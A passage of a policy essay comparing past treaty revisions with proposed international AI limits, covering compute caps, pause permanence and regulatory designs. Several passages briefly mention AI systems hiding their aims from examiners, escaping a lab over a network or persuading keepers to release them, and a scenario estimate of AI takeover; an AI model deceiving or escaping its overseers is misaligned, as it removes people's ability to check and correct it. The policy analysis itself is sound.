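**Chemical weapons.** The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical made or kept as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. Its lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals countries must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, against a former Russian spy. Novichoks were already illegal as weapons but were not on any schedule. Changes to the schedules don't require ratification, but if one country objects, the question goes to a meeting of all members. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change, and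 Russia objected and offered its own. In November 2019 the members agreed to add four entries, the first change ever made to the schedules, and it took effect in June 2020. A Russian chemist had published the structures of several Novichoks in 2008, so the delay was not really due to ignorance.

**Nuclear inspections.** Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked nuclear material that governments had declared. They visited Iraq's research center at Tuwaitha about twice a year but did not see the secret uranium program in other buildings on the same site. The program was discovered after the Gulf War, and in May 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors more information, access at short notice and the right to take samples that can reveal traces of hidden work. Each country has to accept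 the protocol separately, so the countries that inspectors most need to visit can avoid the stronger rules. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but Iran signed it without ratifying it and stopped applying it in 2021.

The 1960 treaty on safety at sea required two-thirds of its members to ratify each change. Governments adopted six sets of changes between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect because too few countries ratified them. Under a new treaty adopted in 1974, a change takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the members object, or members whose fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage do. In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Governments adopted rules on door indicators and cameras in April 1988, and the rules took effect in October 1989.

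This procedure, called tacit acceptance, applies only after governments have adopted a change. In October 2025, after heavy American pressure, members of the International Maritime Organization voted 57 to 49 to wait a year before deciding whether to charge ships for carbon emissions.

### The treaty that could not learn

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans weapons by their purpose, as the chemical treaty does, so it covers germs engineered after governments wrote it. But it created no inspectors, lists of agents or standing scientific panel. Members review the convention about every five years and decide by consensus. Since 2006 they have had a support office with a handful of staff.

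The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its germ weapons program to tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other governments had no way to check. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Members then spent six years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, saying it would endanger trade secrets and biodefense work without catching cheats.

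The Americans had a point that violations of the ban on biological weapons are hard to detect. A company can grow anthrax in tanks similar to those used for vaccines, and it can destroy the evidence quickly. Members could not tell whether anyone was obeying the ban, although the ban had not gone out of date. A better procedure for revising the rules might not have helped much unless inspectors had also found something useful to measure.

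### What the successes had in common

The agreements that revised their rules as knowledge grew had most of these four features: something inspectors could measure, substitutes for what the rule restricted, few producers, and a way to change the rule without a new treaty.

| | Measurable? | Substitutes? | Few producers? | Revision without a new treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, in tonnes | Yes, at a higher price | Yes | Yes, for listed gases |
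| Chemical weapons | Mostly | Yes, other weapons | For the worst agents | Yes |
| Nuclear inspections | Yes, in grams | Partly | Yes | No, each country must agree |
| Safety at sea | Yes, by inspecting ships | Safer designs | No | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Poorly | Yes, other weapons | No | No |
| Compute cap | Yes, in FLOP | Partly | Yes, for chips | Depends on the draft |

Measurements let outsiders catch cheating as well as count production. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries said they were making almost none. Air samples from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after officials there closed illegal factories. Neighboring countries could not detect an illegal AI training run by sampling the air, so an AI agreement would depend more on inspectors and on tracking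 chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to address this problem and argues that verification can make countries more confident that others are keeping their commitments.

The greatest weakness of a compute cap is that some users would have no substitute for the models it forbids. People who lose access to the next general-purpose model can still use existing models or specialized systems, which may be enough for translating documents or reading scans, but companies and armies that want the most capable system available have no alternative. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. DuPont could sell the same customers something else in place of CFCs, but a developer under a cap might have nothing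 comparable to sell except more efficient models, which could be as dangerous as the forbidden ones.

### Thirty-three months

Governments agreed on the first revision of the Montreal Protocol in June 1990, about 33 months after they adopted the treaty in September 1987. The amount of the main CFCs in the air was growing by about 4% a year in the late 1980s, so it rose by roughly 11% over that time. The delay did some harm, but the problem had not grown much by the time of the revision.

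AI is changing far faster. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double nine times in 33 months, a more than 500-fold increase. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, a little over three working days. After nine more doublings, they would manage tasks that take a person about seven years of full-time work.

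The figure describes the recent trend fairly reliably. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This made the task lengths less certain but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A change of that size would put the 33-month increase between about 300-fold and 1,200-fold. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, or how closely danger increases with the length of software tasks.

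The last column of the next table shows how many doublings would occur, at METR's rate, between the event that prompted a rule change and the date the change took effect.

| Change | Prompted by | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichoks added to the schedules | Salisbury attack, 2018 | 27 | 7.5 |
| Rules on ferry doors | *Herald of Free Enterprise*, 1987 | 31 | 9 |
| CFC ban scheduled for 2000 | Antarctic flights, 1987 | 41 | 11 |
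| Stronger nuclear inspections (approval only) | Discoveries in Iraq, 1991 | about 70 | 19 |

However, this comparison is too harsh on a compute cap. METR's trend reflects both growing compute and better methods, and a working cap would hold back the growth in compute. The cap would still go out of date, mainly because training would become more efficient. If methods improve threefold a year, a cap left unchanged for 33 months would end up about 20 times too loose. At tenfold a year, it would be about 560 times too loose. Even a 20-fold error is too large for a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe.

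Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next three years. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in early November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing AI research. A cap on new models might slow that progress too, but researchers could still use existing models.

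### Faster ways to change a limit

Drafters of AI agreements have several ways to beat the Montreal timetable, and these differ in how much power they give to officials.

A schedule written in advance gives officials the least discretion. The treaty could cut the cap to a third of its previous level every January, setting the limits ahead of time as the Kigali amendment does for HFCs up to 2036. The schedule would meet Hayek's tests because everyone would know the rule years ahead. But the drafters would have to guess the rate of progress, and estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year.

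Automatic triggers would let an agreement use newer information. Wagman (2026), *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact might, for example, lower the cap tenfold within 30 days if any model trained just under it can break into a specified set of computer networks. A court could check whether the model had passed the test. But discretion would shift to the people who write and run the tests, and the cap would fall only after someone had built a model that passes them.

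A third approach is to leave numerical thresholds out of the main treaty. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the thresholds in its draft treaty are guesses and suggests that governments could set them separately, as countries agreed on the details of nuclear inspections with the IAEA after signing the main treaty. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a general convention with separate protocols on the most urgent problems, which is how the ozone treaty began. Governments can then revise one part without reopening the rest, but each new protocol might still need ratification.

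The fastest method is to let officials change the limit themselves, as the director of MIRI's proposed technical body could do for 30 days. This returns power to officials, as critics of discretionary commands fear. Tacit acceptance raises a milder version of the same problem, because a change takes effect without a vote in parliament if no diplomat objects, and few voters will notice it.

But an agreement can update its rules much faster than the Montreal Protocol without giving anyone emergency powers. For example, an expert panel could measure training efficiency every six months, with a new cap taking effect a month later unless enough governments objected. The cap would be at most seven months out of date. Just before each change, it would be about 1.9 times too loose if efficiency tripled each year, and about 3.8 times too loose if efficiency rose tenfold. Drafters could allow for this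 by setting the cap at a quarter of the level they would otherwise choose. Developers would lose some useful work, but officials could not change the rule overnight.

That margin would cover steady progress but not a sudden jump. Another discovery as large as the transformer, with its roughly sevenfold saving, could make the cap outdated between reviews. Drafters who worry about such jumps could set the cap lower still or keep a short-lived emergency power that a court can review.

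## Would a worldwide limit be lifted once it was no longer needed?

Governments revised the Montreal Protocol mostly in one direction, toward stricter limits. An AI limit might need to move the other way. Suppose governments cap training in 2027, and by 2035 researchers have learned to control far more capable systems. The cap would then do harm every year that it stayed in place. Critics of global regulation have four reasons to think it would stay:

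- Nobody could see what the cap was costing. When one country bans something useful, its citizens can look at countries that allow it, but a worldwide ban leaves no such place.
- The people who would gain from lifting it would not know who they were. A patient cannot campaign for a treatment that no AI model has found, which is the kind of unseen loss that Kirzner described.
- Officials who run the cap would owe their jobs and budgets to it, and would fear blame for a disaster more than for lost benefits.
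- Ending a treaty limit takes agreement. If the rules require consensus, one government that likes the limit can keep it.

Rules that are too strict should last longer than rules that are too lax, because a lax rule usually causes visible harm and the victims demand a stricter one, while an overly strict rule creates no such pressure. But this reasoning fails for a disaster that leaves no survivors, since extinction is irreversible and governments can still lift a needless cap 20 years late. The strength of the argument against a cap therefore depends on how likely the cap is to become permanent.

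### A pause without an end

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made this case in two posts in 2026. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he objects to the word "pause" because it suggests that researchers will soon find reliable ways to control AI. He sees little sign of that, so rules that last as long as regulators express concern could last a very long time.

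Hanson also expects the rules to spread. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, though the rate could be anywhere from threefold to 30-fold. At tenfold, work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. Regulators who wanted to hold AI abilities at a fixed level would have to watch a few companies at first, then many data centers, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers. No clear line separates AI from other software, and agencies often widen their scope even when technology isn't changing. He concludes that even a regime that only decided who could build the most powerful systems would in effect need a world government.

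*This Time Is Always Different* adds that no committee has ever had the power to hold back a big change until the committee judged it good, and then let it through. Committees have typically blocked changes indefinitely, and outside forces have ended the blocks. It calls the powers that a global pause would require "scary huge".

A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that Hanson's examples of harmful bans come from regions that blocked a change while others went ahead, whereas a global pause would leave no other region to show what was lost by waiting. The lack of a comparison limits what Hanson can infer from those examples, but it would also make an overlong pause harder to recognize.

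Hanson's claim about committees is too strong. Drug agencies hold back new medicines until they are satisfied with the evidence, and then approve many of them. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It resumed the funding in December 2017 after writing a review procedure. These changes were much smaller than the arrival of superintelligence would be, but they show that officials sometimes lift restrictions.

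His view of the stakes is also unusual. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants and thinks people should expect to lose conflicts with them, as parents do with grown children. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that AIs would kill humans. Most people would presumably accept a higher risk of a pause that lasts too long than he would to avoid that outcome.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett gave a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban, or keep extending a short pause. His example of an extension is Germany, which ordered a three-month shutdown of its older nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The shutdown became part of a plan to close every reactor,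 and the last ones closed in 2023.

Barnett thinks an AI pause would be extended by default, for two reasons. First, an AI system might hide its aims even under close examination, so developers who had to prove that a system was safe could wait decades. Second, chips and better methods would accumulate during the pause, which researchers call an overhang. Ending the pause would then cause a sudden jump in AI ability. Governments that foresaw the jump would hesitate to allow it, and their delay would make it bigger.

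He divides past moratoriums into those that governments soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. His indefinite bans include the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which the 1963 test-ban treaty made into law. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, so the original moratorium lasted less than three years. The treaty has lasted because fallout is still harmful, so keeping it is not a mistake.

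Barnett also argues that a country that broke a long pause could become richer than the rest of the world combined. Making every country comply for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. But if the temptation to break a pause is that strong, most pauses would collapse long before they became permanent. His two arguments are consistent only for a pause with extremely powerful enforcement, which is the kind he should worry about most but also the hardest to establish.

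### Lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that powerful enforcement could outlive its purpose. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asked whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. Past ones weakened when their founders died. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and China began moving toward a market economy after Mao.

In chapter highlights posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that a totalitarian state that wants to keep up with freer rivals has to expose its future leaders to outside influences, and some of them lose faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could choose successors who had never seen an alternative.

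Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a global totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He warned in a 2008 Econlib post that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for creating it, though he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. The Volokh Conspiracy put the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two at far less than 50%, even if a world government already existed.

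Spread evenly over a thousand years, Caplan's 5% is about 0.005% a year. The skilled forecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 works out to almost the same yearly figure. People who trust both numbers cannot dismiss either danger as too small to matter. To judge a particular treaty, they need to know how much it would change each risk, but Caplan's figure cannot be used to estimate that because it covers every route to tyranny.

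A pact that limits training runs would leave separate governments in place, and their future leaders could still see how people live elsewhere, so Caplan's argument is much weaker against such a pact than against a world government. Caplan's argument would become stronger if enforcement spread to ordinary computers, as Hanson predicts. Barnett quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined scenario in which everyone must wear a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that lets officials watch for anyone building a catastrophic weapon. With AI, analyzing those recordings would cost little.

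### Four restrictions and what ended them

If the permanence argument is right, restrictions should outlast their reasons unless some place rejects them and people elsewhere can see what they are missing. History can partly test this. The table lists four restrictions that people often cite. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined from different organisms.

| Restriction | Imposed by | Planned review or end | Outcome |
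|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on commercial whaling, 1982 | International Whaling Commission | Review by 1990 | Still in force |
| Strictest listing of cannabis, 1961 | UN drug convention | None | Removed in 2020 |
| Ban on civil supersonic flight over land, 1973 | United States | None | President ordered its repeal in 2025 |
| Halt to some recombinant-DNA experiments, 1974 | Researchers themselves | Conference in 1975 | Replaced by rules that officials soon relaxed |

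The whaling commission voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Earlier quotas had failed badly, partly because Soviet fleets secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. By the early 1990s the commission's scientists had designed a cautious method for setting quotas and unanimously recommended it. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chair of the scientific committee resigned. The commission accepted the method a year later but has never used it to allow a hunt.

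Norway had formally objected to the ban on commercial whaling, so it was not bound by it. It resumed commercial hunting in 1993 and has since taken several hundred minke whales in most years from a population of around 100,000 or more, with no sign of a collapse. A dissenting country therefore supplied good evidence that minkes can withstand some hunting, but the rule did not change. Changing it takes a three-quarters majority, and most member countries have no whalers who would benefit. Many of their citizens also think killing whales is wrong, however many minkes there are. Conservation still justifies the ban for blue whales, which remain scarce, but not for Norway's minkes.

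The 1961 drug convention put cannabis in the same category as heroin, a category for drugs whose dangers are not offset by substantial medical use. The World Health Organization's expert committee did not fully review that judgment until 2018. By then the Netherlands had tolerated small sales since 1976, California had allowed medical use since 1996, and American regulators had approved an epilepsy drug made from the plant. Much of the evidence came from places that stretched or defied the international rules. In December 2020, the vote to remove cannabis from the strictest list passed by only 27 to 25. That listing had lost its justification years earlier, though there was still a case for the ordinary controls that remain.

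The American ban on supersonic flight had a solid basis. In 1964 the government had subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 sonic booms over six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. But officials banned speed rather than noise, so even a quiet supersonic plane was illegal, and manufacturers had little reason to design one for the world's largest market.

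Other countries were free to allow such flights, but many had similar bans. The Soviet Union ran about 55 supersonic passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata in 1977 and 1978, then stopped, and the world learned very little from them about quiet planes. The useful evidence came from inside the United States, where Boom Supersonic, flying with special permission, broke the sound barrier over California in January 2025 without an audible boom on the ground. President Trump ordered the ban repealed that June. A limit on noise would still make sense, but the ban on speed lasted over 50 years without any treaty.

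By contrast, limits on recombinant DNA research were loosened within a few years. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as adding genes from tumor viruses to bacteria. A conference the following February replaced the halt with safety precautions, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules that still forbade the riskiest work. Researchers then tested the danger in a high-security laboratory by exposing mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus. They found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules from January 1979, and by 1982 most experiments needed no special approval.

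Foreign rivalry helped a little. In 1978 a Harvard team took an insulin experiment to a British military laboratory because it could not get a suitably secure one at home. But most of the evidence came from experiments the rules allowed. The original reason for strict rules had largely disappeared, except for work with dangerous germs, which still requires precautions.

Four well-known cases cannot show how often restrictions remain after the reasons for them are gone. They suggest that a dissenting jurisdiction can fail to end an outdated restriction, as Norway did, and that a restriction can end without one, as with recombinant DNA. It seems to matter more whether the people who decide would gain from lifting the rule. NIH paid for much of the research it was restricting and wanted it to succeed, whereas most members of the whaling commission lose nothing by keeping their ban. An AI cap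 would be closer to the NIH rules in this respect, because the United States and China would both have companies and armies eager to see it lifted.

### Would anyone forget to restart?

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, rejects the argument that a limit would be permanent in *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026). She thinks the stakes of too much regulation are minuscule beside the stakes of too little. She also thinks that if people stopped AI development, they would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time. If the technology is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people will not forget about it. She compares those who hold the opposite view to someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again.

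Grace's two claims depend on each other. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a thousand years ahead of it, and each year is worth 1 unit without more advanced AI and 2 units with it. A cap that reduces the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains about 20 units, which is 1% of 2,000. Each year of delay loses 1 unit, so the cap is worthwhile if it lasts less than about 20 years. But a permanent cap loses 1,000 units, so a 2% chance of permanence would cancel the gain. If the cap reduced the risk by ten points, cancelling the gain would take a 20% chance of permanence.

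The answer also depends on how much weight future people get compared with people alive today. Barnett cites Bostrom's argument that a delay of more than 10 million years may be worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one percentage point, because so many people could live in the far future. Barnett gives more weight to people alive today, many of whom would die waiting for better medicine.

A limit might also do lasting damage even if governments lifted it on time. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that progress in AI depends on a huge, self-sustaining flow of investment, and that a pause would frighten investors and leave only cheaper chips to drive progress. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, cheaper chips alone would take 20 to 30 years to provide a thousand times as much compute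 for the same money. The delay would be long but not permanent, and investors would probably return sooner if they expected large profits. However, a ruined industry would have less money to lobby for the limit's removal.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes both dangers seriously. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) supports "building the brakes", which means preparing to slow AI down if the evidence shows that safety requires it. It distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. Under a treaty that only halts progress, officials have no procedure for ending the halt. Adding green-lighting would require somebody to judge each step, and Carlsmith worries that rival countries might have to share secret methods so that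 inspectors could do this.

Carlsmith warns that international restraint could concentrate power in a few hands, give authoritarian governments an advantage, create an overhang or provoke a political backlash. He accepts that these harms could outweigh the benefits of restraint even while AI still posed some danger. This suggests a better test for lifting a limit than requiring proof of safety, which Barnett thinks nobody could provide. Officials would compare the risk of resuming development with the risk of staying stopped.

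One of Carlsmith's examples raises the opposite worry, that a limit would end too early. In it, a country that rushes alone to build superintelligence runs a 50% risk of human extinction, while the risk is 10% if both rivals go slowly. If the country values a future it leads at 100, a shared future at 70 and extinction at 0 (figures invented here for illustration), going slowly is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63 and rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the country keeps to the limit.

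Now suppose safety research gradually makes rushing less dangerous. Once the risk from rushing falls below 37%, rushing is worth more than 63, so the country would gain by breaking the agreement. Rushing would still be almost four times as dangerous as going slowly. The country could keep to the agreement for longer if it expected its rival to respond by rushing too or by imposing penalties. But if countries value winning this much, the limit is more likely to collapse while they still need it than to last forever.

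### Expiry dates

A limit with an expiry date ends if governments cannot agree to renew it. The whaling ban ends only if three-quarters of the voting members vote to end it, so a little over a quarter can keep it in place. If it had been set to expire in 1990 unless three-quarters voted to renew it, a minority of that size could have ended it. With an expiry date, a limit's defenders also have to produce their evidence by a fixed day, which the whaling commission's promise to "consider" changes did not require.

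A worldwide limit cannot create the evidence that it is no longer needed. If nobody may train large models, officials may know little more about their dangers after ten years than they did at the start. Hanson thinks people learn to control things mainly by working with them. *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly argues that safety researchers would have to test their ideas on weaker models. The recombinant-DNA rules avoided this problem by letting researchers do some of the feared experiments in secure laboratories. But nobody knows how secure a laboratory would have to be to contain an AI system that might escape over a network or persuade its keepers to release it.

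An expiry date does not ensure that governments will end a measure either. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave 16 new surveillance powers an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Politicians will usually renew a safety measure rather than risk being blamed for an attack.

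A limit with a fixed end date can also expire while the danger remains. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and ran out in February 2026, though the weapons were as destructive as ever. An AI cap with a known end date would let companies prepare for its end. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter kept doubling every nine months, it would grow 16-fold during a three-year cap, and developers could use the new chips for much larger training runs as soon as the cap ended. Raising the cap in steps would avoid the worst of this jump, but somebody would have to decide whether each step was safe.

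### Withdrawal clauses

A withdrawal clause lets one country act on its own judgment without persuading the others. Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters, but ended its hunt in the Antarctic. Bolivia left the 1961 drug convention in 2012 because the convention forbade the Andean tradition of chewing coca leaves, and rejoined a year later with an exception for coca. Fifteen countries objected to the exception, far fewer than the third of members needed to block it. In both cases the country that left bore most of the consequences, so the others could tolerate its experiment.

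North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, which is closer to what drafters of an AI limit fear. MIRI's draft would take away a departing member's large chip clusters, so a country could leave the agreement but still could not train the forbidden models. Its departure would therefore provide no evidence about whether the cap was still needed.

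Either the United States or China could end a cap that it thought was no longer needed. The pact could hardly survive if either walked out, and each has nuclear weapons, so the other would be very reluctant to attack its data centers. A smaller country that thought the cap was no longer needed would have to persuade one of them.

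## Can an agreement limit shared risks and still leave room for experiment and exit?

Suppose a company wants to train a model with ten times as much compute as any before it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, nobody could legally train it. Under open competition between countries, the company would need only one willing government. Several proposals fall between these extremes, and they differ on who would decide, on what evidence, and whether another country could decide otherwise.

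### A minimum standard for countries that trade

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. It would work in four steps:

1. Member governments agree on minimum standards for regulating AI.
2. Each country writes its own law to meet them. A country too small to run a regulator can ask the organization to monitor its companies.
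3. The organization audits whether each country's law meets the standards and whether the country enforces it.
4. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

Aviation already has a similar arrangement. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. For AI, Trager and colleagues suggest that members might have to license developers, data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and models that take more than 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI would ban training above that level.

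The organization's auditors would judge regulators and would not need to understand every model. Governments would inspect their own companies, which would make it harder for rival countries to learn trade secrets. But the auditors would have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore rely only on absolute bans, while other countries allow some uses under certain conditions. An agreement written for one kind of law would not fit the other well. Members would also have to choose the minimum standard and revise it as training methods improve.

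Countries could experiment above the agreed minimum without adding to the shared danger. Amodei wants a similar relationship between the US federal government and the states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

The company with the giant model would apply to its national regulator before training. It would describe its methods, data and hardware, and either the company or outside testers would assess the risks. Another certified country could reach a different decision, because the organization certifies regulators and does not review each license. This creates a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten regulators each independently make a wrong approval 10% of the time, a company that can apply to all of them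 has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong approval. Members could reduce this risk by requiring a second regulator, chosen by the organization by lot, to agree. The chance of a wrong approval would fall to about 4%, but if each regulator wrongly refused a tenth of safe runs, the second regulator would block about 11% of them.

Trade gives countries a strong reason to join. Trager and colleagues cite a study that found treaties with trade provisions much more likely to achieve their aims. They suggest making the import ban a condition of certification, so that every member would have the ban in its own law. Punishing a violator, which usually takes political effort, would then be the default, and members would have to make an effort to avoid it.

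Under the same design, the exit of one large market could lead other members to leave. Suppose a country earns $100 billion a year from selling AI-dependent goods abroad and would gain $50 billion from laxer rules. It stays certified while members make up 60% of its foreign market, because leaving would cost it $60 billion. If a member with 15% of that market withdraws, the country would lose only $45 billion by leaving, so it leaves too.

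The ban would also be hard to enforce, since a car part designed with an uncertified model looks like any other. And the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could build a dangerous system for its army without losing its certificate.

### Regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a different plan in 2019 and restated it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). There they argue that governments cannot turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough, but that industry should not settle questions of value for everyone else. Under their plan, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that they can achieve that outcome, and every bank must buy the services of a licensed one. The government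 audits the private regulators against the outcome.

This plan answers part of Kirzner's criticism of regulation because a private regulator, unlike an official, can profit from finding a cheaper way to reach the required outcome. It might, for example, write software that continually samples a bank's transactions. The government does not need to know the best method, but it must choose an outcome and measure it.

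A private regulator could work in many countries, with a license from each. Governments could require different outcomes, perhaps at a higher price, or accept tests from a regulator licensed elsewhere. Companies could also change regulators without leaving the country, which would give them a new kind of exit.

That exit could do harm, because companies may prefer a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that put together mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave many bad securities their top rating. A government audit can catch leniency where failures are common, as with biased hiring software that makes thousands of decisions a month. Audits of past results are much less useful for catastrophes. If a careless private regulator let each of its 20 clients run a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of causing one, it would have a 98% chance of a clean record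 after one year and an 82% chance after ten.

A private regulator would decide whether the company's precautions would achieve the outcome the government had set. Since no model of that size exists, the evidence would have to come from smaller models and from safeguards the regulator could inspect. Another country could set a less strict outcome and let the training go ahead there, unless governments had first agreed on a minimum.

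### Permits that companies can trade

A permit scheme limits the total amount of something and lets companies buy and sell the right to it, whereas a tax puts a price on that thing.

The most ambitious version for AI is Plan A, a scenario that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes the scenario's permit scheme. Countries restrict AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, cap their total production of computing hardware and robots, and auction permits to build them. Companies may resell the permits, and the state pays the auction revenue to citizens as a dividend. Because companies pay before they build, the scheme is harder to evade than a tax on existing machines.

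Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit on growth as one doubling a year. If that limit applied to computing capacity, growth would be slower than the 2.6-fold increase Epoch AI found in the year to November 2026, but capacity would still grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

Permits would give officials some knowledge that a compute cap does not. Suppose governments allow 10 million new chips a year, companies would otherwise have bought 14 million, and a permit sells for $12,000. Officials then know that one more chip would be worth about $12,000 more to some buyer than it costs to make. They would not have to decide whether hospitals or film studios should get the chip. But the price reflects only what buyers expect to earn, so it leaves out unforeseen discoveries and harm to bystanders. Officials could not tell from the price whether 10 million is a safe total.

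A company training a giant model could buy enough permits, or rent existing chips, without anyone examining its plans. A limit on the total number of permits therefore needs a separate limit on the largest training runs. A country could not legally issue extra permits, but it could regulate the use of AI differently from others. A rich company might buy up permits to keep rivals small, so the scheme would need rules against hoarding.

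Letting companies save permits for later could also be dangerous. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes allowances that companies may keep or sell. Saving them does little harm in that scheme, which covers inference and aims to reward efficiency. But if companies could save training allowances, one of them could use several years' worth on a single enormous training run.

Ordinary computers are another gap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A treats a secret project as feasible if one actor could gather the equivalent of 5–10% of all 2026 consumer hardware. If consumer production were on course to roughly double, governments might have to extend the permits to consumer chips, redesign those chips so they cannot train AI, or both. Hanson's fear that controls would spread from a few companies to ordinary computers is therefore reasonable,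 though redesigned chips would need less surveillance than he expects.

### Rules for how companies use their compute

Plan A depends on a deal between the United States and China. In August 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, suggested rules that the United States could adopt alone. Its *How to pace the US frontier* has four options, which the table applies to the giant model.

| Rule | What auditors must find out | Effect on the giant model |
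|---|---|---|
| All compute serves outside customers | Whether any chips do other work | No training |
| At least 70% serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Who used the compute and whether the company published the results | Training must fit into the remaining 5% |
| Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which uses of AI count as AI research | Training is legal, but the newest models may not help |
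| The risk of catastrophe stays below about 1% a month | How large the risk is | Training is legal if the assessors' average estimate is low enough |

Under the second rule, a run that would have taken three months on half of the company's chips would take 30 months on 5% of them. Auditors would not have to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, which the group thinks regulators would find very difficult. Since the company must publish its results, it would fund any hidden capabilities research alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Officials would need less knowledge to enforce this rule, but the requirement to publish could discourage companies from testing safety methods on their most secret and most relevant code.

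The group would rather slow progress later, when the danger is greater, but a fixed share of compute mostly adds time while systems are still fairly weak. It therefore considers the risk ceiling the best rule if governments can implement it well. Outside assessors would have the same access as employees, and the government would average their estimates. In the group's example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the ceiling cuts this to about 40%. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month would reach a cumulative risk of 40% in about 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

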